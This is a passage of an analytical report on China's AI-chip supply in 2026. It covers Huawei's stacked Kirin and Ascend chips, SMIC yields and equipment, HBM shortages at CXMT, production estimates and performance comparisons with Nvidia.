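Huawei's newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, gains density without a finer process. It appeared with the Mate 90 series around 1 October 2026, a week after the summit. The chip consists of two stacked dies, or pieces of silicon, a technique Huawei calls LogicFolding. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes copper contacts that join the dies face to face and about 80,000 vertical connections that carry power and signals up through the lower die. These vertical connections take up about 8 per cent of the lower die's usable area.

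Each die measures about 121 square millimetres, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese report on the first photographs of the chip. Huawei says that transistor density rose from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre, but it counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one. Counting the area of both layers gives 238 / 2 = 119 million, which is lower than the previous chip's 155 million. Huawei's method also gives higher densities than SemiAnalysis's, so their figures aren't comparable. Folding shortens the wires and saves power, but SMIC has to process roughly twice as much silicon for each phone.

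The evidence on how SMIC made the chip is weaker than for the Kirin 9030. Bùi says SMIC made the upper die with N+3 and the lower with the older N+2, but notes that neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. IT之家 credits the same claim to a user of the social network X who had studied the photographs. How much logic Huawei has folded is also debatable. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, describes the lower die as mostly cache (fast memory for data in immediate use) and input and output circuits. Bùi says that each major block spans both dies, with the computing parts above and their cache below. Together, these descriptions suggest that Huawei has so far stacked logic mostly on memory rather than on more logic.

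Epoch AI reports that Huawei plans to use the technique in its Ascend AI chips in 2030, after several more generations of phone chips. Bonding and cooling are harder for AI chips because they are much larger and draw hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip.

### AI chips

Teardowns of AI chips offer less support for the idea that China is self-sufficient. The Ascend 910B appears to be domestic. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC was believed to have made the chip's main die with its N+1 process, and that the die was considerably larger than the one TSMC made for the original Ascend 910. But the more powerful 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, contained processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo, in breach of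 the export controls.

The 910C therefore shows that Huawei can design an AI chip and get it assembled, but it is little evidence of what SMIC can make. The Ascend 950, the 2026 model, will be a better test of SMIC because Epoch AI expects its dies to come largely from SMIC's N+3 process. Its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for each of the 910C's two. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made them smaller to improve yield.

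### Yield

Teardowns can't establish yield, because the chip in a phone bought from a shop has already passed the factory's tests. It would look the same under the microscope whether SMIC had thrown away one chip in five or four in five. Teardowns can't establish volume or cost either, although they do show which steps are likely to be expensive.

SMIC doesn't publish yields for these processes. In June 2024 Asia Financial reported that four out of five Ascend 910B chips were defective, a yield of 20 per cent. Morgan Stanley later put the yield of SMIC's AI chips at around 30 per cent, according to a news report that huemens posted in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* on a defence forum. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that the bank also halved its forecast of Chinese AI-chip revenue because of SMIC's yields. An older Korean report, copied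 to SemiWiki, had forecast a yield of about 30 per cent for SMIC's planned 5 nm process and a price about 50 per cent above TSMC's.

The highest yield figure in circulation is 60 to 70 per cent for a 5 nm-class process. It came from an anonymous tipster, and Wccftech reported it along with another tipster's view that it was invented. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights, was more cautious about N+3. He expected "significant yield challenges" because of the closely spaced wires, according to 3DTested.

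These numbers may disagree less than they seem to, because yield depends heavily on the size of the chip. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the chance that a die escapes them all is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI works through an example that assumes a yield of 70 per cent for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same factory would then get:

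| Die area | Yield |
|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 70% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950 die) | 35% |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C die) | 18% |
| 800 mm² (near the largest size possible) | 12% |

So one process could yield 70 per cent for phone chips but only 18 to 35 per cent for dies the size of those in Huawei's AI chips. The 70 per cent is an assumption, so the table doesn't show SMIC's actual yields. It does show why successful phones are poor evidence of plentiful AI chips, and why Huawei would accept smaller dies. Designers can also make some damaged AI chips usable by switching off the faulty cores, so a reported yield depends on how many working cores a chip must have to be counted as good.

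### SMIC's accounts

SMIC's revenue reached a record $9.3 billion in 2025, but its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 22.0 to 19.2 per cent in the fourth quarter. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) attributed the fall partly to poor 7 nm yields. Business had improved by the second quarter of 2026, when SMIC earned $3 billion in revenue, used 93.7 per cent of its capacity and told customers that prices would go up, according to James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026).

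SMIC's profits can rise without its technology improving. The export controls keep Chinese designers of AI chips from using TSMC, so SMIC can raise its prices even if its yields stay low. AI demand can also be for chips other than AI processors. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, gives third-quarter revenue as $3.19 billion, about 91 per cent of it from China. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited strong demand for AI-related chips, but his examples were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. SMIC can make many of these on older processes largely unrelated to N+3.

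Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, on government orders. Hua Hong aimed to produce several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, which cites Reuters. That is a small amount, but a second producer makes China less dependent on SMIC's factories and weakens controls aimed at SMIC alone. The licensing also suggests that officials were not satisfied with what SMIC could supply. Design & Reuse's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that China wanted to increase advanced output fivefold.

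### The machines behind the chips

3DTested reports that SMIC developed N+3 with machines it had bought before 2022 and some domestic ones. Chinese equipment suppliers are strongest in wafer cleaning and etching, have made progress in film deposition, and are weakest in lithography. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a DUV lithography machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. Testing is a much earlier stage than running a factory on such machines.

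Beijing is trying to speed this up by guaranteeing customers for Chinese suppliers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the machines for new capacity from domestic companies. The rule was unpublished, and officials relaxed it for advanced production lines where no adequate Chinese machine existed. Those are the lines that would make AI chips, so the exception suggests officials didn't think domestic machines were good enough for that work.

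China also still imports chipmaking machines. It accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025. All the machines it bought were DUV machines, and many were for factories making older kinds of chip. Equipment for stacking dies is even easier to buy. Epoch AI found that the controls don't cover most of the machines that cut, align and bond dies, but do cover some that make the vertical connections. Besi, a Dutch company that makes bonding machines, got about 27 per cent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent by the fourth quarter. Its figures don't show how many of those machines went to Huawei's suppliers. The Chinese company Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026.

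Because the US controls also cover servicing, SMIC's engineers do some of the maintenance on American machines without the manufacturers' training. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* reported in May 2025 that the resulting maintenance problems, along with problems with newly installed machines, had lowered yields and disrupted output. Some of the new machines had skipped the usual assembly and testing at the manufacturer because SMIC wanted them quickly. The incident shows that a control on servicing can reduce production years after the machines arrive, though it doesn't show that SMIC's machines are wearing out.

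### China's EUV effort

With its own EUV machine, China could avoid much of the extra patterning. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

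Besides generating EUV light, the machine must collect it with extremely smooth mirrors, because glass lenses absorb it, and project a pattern onto the wafer with errors of no more than a nanometre or two. A production machine must do this for well over a hundred wafers an hour, day after day, and break down rarely enough that the factory can plan around it. A first working chip from the Shenzhen prototype would be an important result, but it wouldn't show that the machine could achieve that speed and reliability. ASML had a prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came out in 2019.

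China may be faster because it knows the approach works and has hired people who have done it before. Epoch AI still thinks Chinese machines are unlikely to matter until after 2030, and that SMIC will be limited to roughly 5 nm-class density in a single layer until then. Any Chinese official confident about chip supply in September 2026 was therefore relying on DUV machines, which for the most advanced chips came almost entirely from ASML.

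## Production estimates: how many AI chips China can make

Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes how many AI chips it makes, so analysts estimate output from the supplies that go into a chip, or from leaked plans, prices and revenue. Their estimates for Huawei in 2026 range from about 250,000 to 1.5 million chips. Most of that difference comes from assumptions about the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because SMIC can probably make more AI processors than Huawei can get HBM for.

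### A worked example

A forward estimate multiplies the number of wafers a factory processes by the dies on each wafer and the yield, then divides by the number of dies in each product. The result is the number of chips the factory could support, though memory supply limits how many can be completed. The example here is the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 2026 chip meant mainly for training AI models. The inputs come largely from Epoch AI and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis study.

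| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and finer, 2026 | 60,000 wafers a month | Estimate by Patel and colleagues |
| Wafers for this chip | 10,000 a month | Assumed for this example |
| Area of each processor die | 400 mm² | Reported, approximate |
| Yield | 35% | Assumed, from the defect rate in the previous section |
| Processor dies per chip | 2 | Reported |
| HBM stacks per chip | 4 | Huawei's documentation |
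| Share of chips that survive packaging | 80% | Assumed by Epoch AI for earlier Ascend chips |
| HBM stacks from CXMT, 2026 | 2 million | Forecast by Patel and colleagues |
| Huawei's share of those stacks | 75% | Assumed by Epoch AI |

A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 177 dies ignoring losses at the curved edge. A standard correction for those losses reduces the number to 143. At a yield of 35 per cent, about 50 of them work. Over a year, 120,000 wafers give 6 million working dies, enough for 3 million two-die chips, of which 2.4 million remain after packaging losses.

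The memory supports far fewer. Three-quarters of 2 million stacks is 1.5 million, enough for 375,000 chips with four stacks each, of which 300,000 survive packaging. Huawei could therefore finish 300,000 chips, and most of the processor dies would sit in storage. Changing the yield and the memory supply gives these results:

| Yield | HBM stacks from CXMT | Chips the processors allow | Chips the memory allows | Output |
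|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2 million | 2.4 million | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 20% | 2 million | 1.4 million | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 70% | 2 million | 4.8 million | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 35% | 1 million | 2.4 million | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 35% | 4 million | 2.4 million | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| 35% | 20 million | 2.4 million | 3 million | 2.4 million |

Memory limits output in this estimate, so doubling the memory supply would double the number of chips, while doubling the yield would add none. The yield would have to fall to about 4 per cent before processors became the limit. The assumption of 10,000 wafers a month is the weakest input, because SMIC's 60,000 wafers include older 7 nm-class production as well as the N+3 process that the 950 is expected to use. It has limited effect on the estimate, however, since even 2,000 wafers a month would support 480,000 chips.

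The capacity figure also leaves out factories that Huawei is building for itself. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024, the fourth-highest in the world, and cited reports that these factories could together out-produce SMIC in 2026. If those reports are right, the supply of processor dies limits production of chips that use HBM even less.

### The stockpile of foreign memory

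Chinese companies bought much of the memory they have used since 2024 just before US export controls on it took effect. Suppliers had until the end of December 2024 to comply. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month after Washington announced the controls, and China's total purchases reached 13 million. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that total was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

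Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 2.8 million stacks left at the start of 2026, enough to make 280,000 more 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025 Huawei had packaged about 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Those chips needed about 6.1 million stacks, or 7.6 million including packaging losses.

Epoch AI adds 150,000 910Cs to these, assuming that smuggled memory covered part of the 2025 production, preserving some of the stockpile. The researchers inferred the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, using an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. They call this part of the estimate highly speculative. Patel and colleagues had expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, several months before the date Epoch AI expected.

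### CXMT and the gap to the Korean suppliers

With the stockpile nearly gone, Huawei depends increasingly on CXMT. The company dates from 2016 and is now China's leading maker of DRAM, the type of memory chip inside an HBM stack, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM*. Its ordinary DRAM is only a couple of years behind that of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. HBM is harder because CXMT must also drill and fill thousands of vertical connections through each chip, thin the chips and bond them without damaging any. If each layer had a 98 per cent chance of surviving, a stack of eight would succeed 85 per cent of the time and a stack of twelve 78 per cent. (These percentages are hypothetical.)

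CXMT can get much of the equipment it needs. Patel and colleagues reported that Japanese suppliers still sold it advanced tools for the vertical connections, and that older bonding machines could replace restricted ones if CXMT ran them more slowly. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu were also building up their stacking capabilities. CXMT was still not on the Entity List in September 2025.

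SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to about 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Little of the 2026 increase can reach customers that year, because a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished Ascend chip. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM at about 240,000 950DTs, including a few that use stacks from XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker. The estimate would be four times as high if it did not account for this delay and for capacity arriving gradually.

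Even that estimate could be too high. Zuhair reported in *China's CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei* that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples and planned to make the next generation, HBM3E, by 2027. But samples can come from a small trial line. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later cited a ZDNet Korea report that CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production in 2026. The 950DT needs HBM3-class memory, so such a delay would postpone most of those 240,000 chips.

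Korean suppliers were by then increasing production of HBM3E and starting mass production of HBM4. China is therefore about two generations behind, and its output is also much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as CXMT expands and its yields improve. Huawei evidently expects better memory by then, since the bandwidth it has announced for its late-2028 chip would require memory between HBM3E and HBM4.

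Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Chinese officials had asked Washington during trade talks to relax the HBM controls, but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. China's negotiators apparently agreed with outside analysts that the HBM shortage hurt most.

### Huawei's own memory

Huawei has also reduced its need for HBM. A second version of the 950, the 950PR, has 128 gigabytes of what Huawei calls its own memory, which seems to mean that Huawei designed it. Epoch AI thinks the memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power kind used in phones, and that CXMT could supply it in quantity. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules are too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

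But this memory delivers only 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's, so Huawei aims the 950PR at processing prompts, which depends less on memory speed. When a chip processes a prompt, it does a lot of calculation for each byte it reads. When it generates the answer, it has to reread much of the model's data for each piece. Using the 950PR for prompts lets Huawei save its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

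Patel and colleagues' forecast was so low partly because in 2025 they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Tom's Hardware has since reported a plan for 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, half the Ascend total in Epoch AI's estimate.

Without the HBM limit, SMIC's wafer supply matters again. At the yields in the worked example, 750,000 950PRs would take about 3,100 wafers a month, and these chips would compete with Huawei's phone chips for advanced capacity. This may explain why Huawei executives complain about a shortage of advanced manufacturing while outside analysts focus on memory, since the two shortages can limit different chips.

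### Comparing the estimates

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Patel and colleagues estimated four times as many and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

| Source | Year | Chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
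| Kessler | 2025 | 200,000 at most | Huawei's AI chips |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | All Ascend chips, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | All Ascend chips |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs, if CXMT were the only source of HBM |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | 600,000 | Huawei's plan for the 910C alone |
| Wall Street Journal | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascend shipments that Huawei expected |
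| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | All Ascend chips, with any memory |

Production estimates are confusing partly because some reports count dies and others count chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported Bloomberg's figure of 600,000 910Cs. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* added that the whole Ascend line could reach 1.6 million dies. At two dies each, the 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies, so the plan implied a total of 800,000 to 1 million chips, depending on whether the other Ascend chips had one die or two.

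Estimates also differ in whether they include foreign parts. Huawei had 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, which SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimated were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. An estimate of what Chinese factories could make in 2025 might exclude those dies, which could explain part of why Kessler's figure is low. It probably does not explain all of the gap, because SemiAnalysis thought SMIC's own output was also well above 200,000. Kessler was defending the controls when he gave his estimate, and Patel and colleagues were arguing for tighter ones on memory, so neither source was disinterested.

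The lowest and highest figures for 2026 in the table are based on similar estimates of how many chips domestic memory can support. Patel and colleagues expected 250,000 to 300,000, and Epoch AI expects about 240,000. Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million also includes 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs with foreign HBM, and 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM. By its estimate, 510,000 chips will use foreign HBM, more than twice as many as will use Chinese HBM.

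Statements from Huawei suggest that Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million is on the high side. 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026), a report on the company's September conference, quotes Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, as saying that the volume of 950PRs on the market was still not large, that systems built on the 950DT were still in testing, and that supply at scale should begin around the turn of the year. If all 320,000 950DTs slipped into 2027, the total would fall to about 1.2 million.

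Revenue gives a rough check on the production estimates. Wu's *Sources*, a Financial Times story, reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. At the early-2026 price of roughly $8,500, 750,000 950PRs would bring in $6.4 billion. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, 320,000 of them would bring in another $6.4 billion. The total of $12.8 billion exceeds Huawei's forecast even without any 910Cs. The forecast makes more sense if Huawei sells few 950DTs this year, though discounts or later payments could also explain the gap.

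Shipments of supernodes, Huawei's name for systems that link many AI chips into one machine, provide a more solid number. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of them to over 370 customers. The largest 910C system has 384 chips, so 1,000 systems of that size would contain 384,000. Huawei didn't say how many were smaller, but its claim is consistent with total 910C production of around a million and harder to reconcile with Kessler's figure.

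### Computing power and Nvidia's output

Unit counts overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's because Huawei's chips are weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes 1.5 million chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million, but that they provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Epoch AI converts each chip into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, based on its peak speed. Huawei's output is 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, its share is 6 per cent.

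The total computing power of the chips Huawei sells is also growing more slowly than the number sold. A 950 counts as about half an H100 on this measure, and a 910C as about four-fifths. By moving production to chips with smaller processor dies and slower memory, Huawei can ship nearly twice as many as in 2025 without doubling their total computing power.

Estimates for 2027 are less detailed. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 80,000 wafers a month, and Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third. But the stockpiled HBM will have run out. Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's computing output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, when it would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents. Making more 950PRs or smuggling in more HBM would raise that share. Smuggling in ten times the domestic supply,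 worth over $40 billion, would raise it to 11 per cent, but an operation that large is implausible.

These projections assume that memory stays the limiting factor and that CXMT expands on schedule. Epoch AI notes that its domestic figures become upper bounds if processors or packaging run short first. The projections could also be too low if CXMT improves faster than expected, as it has with ordinary DRAM. Only an enormous error would change the comparison with Nvidia, but a much smaller one could change whether Chinese customers get enough chips.

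### Other designers and the home market

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer popular with ByteDance, is the largest of Huawei's domestic rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reported that only about one in five of its dies met the required standard and that it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. Memory is also an obstacle. If Huawei takes three-quarters of CXMT's 2 million memory stacks, all other buyers share 500,000 stacks, enough for 125,000 chips with four stacks each. Cambricon would need old stock, smuggled memory or slower memory for the rest of its 500,000-chip target.

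Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also scaling up their own chips. Iluvatar, a smaller designer, doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 this year and gave ByteDance some chips it had meant to use itself, according to a Reuters report summarised in 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). ByteDance's willingness to buy from so many suppliers suggests it can't get enough from any one of them.

*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a June forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese chip suppliers would have 56 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 46 per cent. Chips that internet companies design for themselves would have another 23 per cent, and foreign suppliers' share would fall from 34 to 21 per cent.

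The brokerage Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall more steeply, from about 40 per cent in 2025 to 8 per cent, and Huawei's to rise from a similar level to about 50 per cent, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Bernstein's 2025 figure for Nvidia alone is higher than TrendForce's for all foreign suppliers together, so the two firms must be measuring the market differently. Xu said Huawei's own data put the company ahead of Nvidia, but gave no percentage.

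A rising market share is weak evidence that supply is sufficient. Suppose Huawei and Nvidia each sold 40 of every 100 chips in a market, and Nvidia's sales then dropped to 5 while everyone else's stayed the same. Huawei's share would rise from 40 to 62 per cent even though it made no more chips, and customers would get about a third fewer. Huawei's output has grown, but part of its gain in share comes from Nvidia's disappearance.

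### Supply against demand

At the September conference, about a week before the summit, Xu said Ascend supply was still far from meeting domestic demand and urged suppliers to expand faster. He expected global supply and demand to balance around 2029, and thought China might take longer. Huawei benefits from saying its chips are popular, but admitting it can't fill orders gives customers a reason to look elsewhere.

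Rising prices support his claim. Reuters reported that quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) for a card containing the chip and its memory. The 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. 虎嗅网 attributes much of the increase to the cost of HBM, which also pushed up Cambricon's prices. Since the 950PR probably contains no HBM, its price increase suggests strong demand or a wider memory shortage. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that the older chip had sold out as well.

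The biggest Chinese AI companies want systems large enough to absorb most of this production. Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm, expected six or seven leading Chinese AI laboratories within two years. Each would need a cluster of about 200,000 chips to train its largest models. Together they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million chips, nearly a year of Ascend production at Epoch AI's 2026 rate. Half of that production is 950PRs, which aren't meant for training. The laboratories would also need chips to serve their users, and many other companies want chips too.

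Chinese supply was therefore growing fast but still fell well short of the country's needs when Xi went to Washington. Huawei had acknowledged the shortfall, but Chinese officials could still have taken confidence from the growth. He Hui, who directs semiconductor research at the consultancy Omdia, told the Associated Press in June that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency and supply capabilities". Xu described a fully domestic chip industry as unavoidable and achievable, even with somewhat inferior products, but also asked suppliers to hurry.

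So MLex's explanation depends on the weaker of its two possible premises, a belief that Chinese factories will soon make enough chips. On Xu's timetable, that would not happen until 2029 or later, and until then Chinese companies would lack some of the computing power they want. Officials might accept this shortage for the sake of independence, especially as the companies would bear most of the burden.

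## Chinese chips in use: performance and remaining dependence on Nvidia

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, was only just reaching customers when Xi went to Washington. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that a cloud service running on the 950 series would open in China on 30 September and in the rest of the world on 30 November. The first computing centre built around the 950DT began operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The centre cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million) and serves foreign customers, even though Huawei can't yet fill its orders at home.

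### Chip against chip

The table compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's H200 and B300. The US government now licenses the H200 for export to China but not the B300, the strongest Nvidia chip in wide use. (A GB300 combines B300s with Nvidia's own central processors.) The Ascend figures are Huawei's, as listed by Epoch AI, and the others are Nvidia's.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B300 |
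|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | 1,000 | 1,979 | about 4,500 |
| 4-bit operations a second (trillions) | 2,000 | – | 13,500 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 or 144 | 141 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Power (watts) | not in Huawei's roadmap | up to 700 | up to 1,400 |

Nvidia's H200 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as Huawei's 950DT but has only a fifth more memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 does 4-bit arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT and has twice the bandwidth. Huawei's disadvantage is therefore smallest on work where chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

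The 950DT's lower price makes up for some of this, though less than it did earlier in the year. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, at which the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. In September sellers were quoting $35,000 for a 950DT card. At that price the B300 offers 75 per cent more bandwidth per dollar, although no Chinese company can legally buy one.

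Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has a bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second. Epoch AI expects the gap in arithmetic speed to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, will have 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The 950DT gets about 1 terabyte a second from each of its four memory stacks. At that rate the 960DT would need nine or ten stacks, so Huawei must either find much faster memory or use many more stacks, which are its scarcest component.

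### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 supernode links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, and every chip can send about 400 gigabytes a second to any other (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, 2025). Nvidia's equivalent links 72 chips in a single rack, at 900 gigabytes a second each.

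SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as an Nvidia rack of 72 GB200 chips, for about 1.7 times the computing speed. It therefore uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. China can probably afford this, because at an illustrative 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the system's electricity costs about $390,000 a year, which is small compared with the several million dollars' worth of chips it contains.

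Memory is a more serious problem. A CloudMatrix 384 has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory per chip, or 3,072 in total, compared with 576 in Nvidia's rack. Huawei's stacks are an older type, but the system uses more than five times as many to get 1.7 times the computing speed. Memory already limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can finish.

The network also needs many parts that can fail. High-speed copper links work only over short distances, so the connections between racks are optical. SemiAnalysis counted nearly 7,000 optical modules in one CloudMatrix 384. If each lasted five years on average, one would fail about every six hours. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu et al., 2025), a Huawei paper, cites an estimate that the average time between failures in a cluster of 100,000 chips would be under 30 minutes.

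The network that Liao and colleagues propose takes advantage of where the data goes during training. They analysed an in-house model with 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. About 97 per cent of the traffic came from splitting single layers and single texts among chips, and software can mostly keep that traffic between neighbours. So they give neighbouring chips fast direct links and distant chips slower ones:

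1. The 64 chips in a rack connect mainly through copper cables about a metre long. Such cables make up 87 per cent of all the cabling.
2. Sixteen racks form a group of 1,024 chips.
3. Eight groups connect through switches, for a total of 8,192 chips.
4. Each rack has a 65th chip, which takes over if one of the others fails.

The design needs 98 per cent fewer large switches and 93 per cent fewer optical modules than a conventional network that gives every chip full bandwidth to every other, and it slows training by at most 7 per cent. These are Huawei's own results from comparing two ways of wiring the same kind of chip, so they are of little use for comparison with Nvidia's systems.

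Huawei's new Atlas 950 system uses this design. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes a second per chip, which Epoch AI takes to mean 1 terabyte a second in each direction. That figure covers only how fast a chip can send data into the network. Data for a distant chip may pass through several shared links and arrive more slowly. Huawei hasn't published measurements of any slowdown.

### Running models

Running a model suits weaker chips better than training one. A company can divide users' requests among many copies of the model, so a failed chip interrupts only some requests. Training is a single calculation, often lasting weeks, in which thousands of chips exchange results at every step. The slowest chip holds up the others, and a failure can force the whole run to restart from its last saved copy.

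Zuo and colleagues tested the CloudMatrix 384 by running DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens (words or parts of words) a second while users waited less than 50 milliseconds for each one. When they cut the permitted wait to 15 milliseconds, each chip's output fell to 538 tokens a second.

They report better efficiency than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800, but they measure efficiency as tokens per unit of rated computing speed. Generating text depends more on memory bandwidth than on computing speed. This measure therefore favors the Ascend chip, which has nearly as much bandwidth as an H100 but about a quarter less 8-bit computing speed.

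DeepSeek now runs its own service partly on Ascend chips. On 1 December 2026 it published DeepInfer, the software it uses for this, along with operating data. Chi and Xu (2026) reported the data in the Global Times article *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens, and the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds. One chip in Zuo and colleagues' test would have needed about 15 seconds to read that much text, so DeepSeek is presumably reusing work from earlier requests, which often contain much of the same text.

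Each Ascend card brought in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a card costing 250,000 yuan would earn back its price in about three months of continuous use, not counting electricity and other costs. This is the best evidence that Ascend chips can support a commercial service.

MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, went further and designed its M4 model around the hardware. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, so storing it at 4 bits per parameter takes at least ten of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Xinhua reported that each chip generates 1,589 tokens a second when each user receives 100 a second, enough for about 16 users at once. It said this was three times the output of Kimi-K3.1, a model from Beijing's Moonshot AI, on Nvidia's GB300. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, describes the result as parity.

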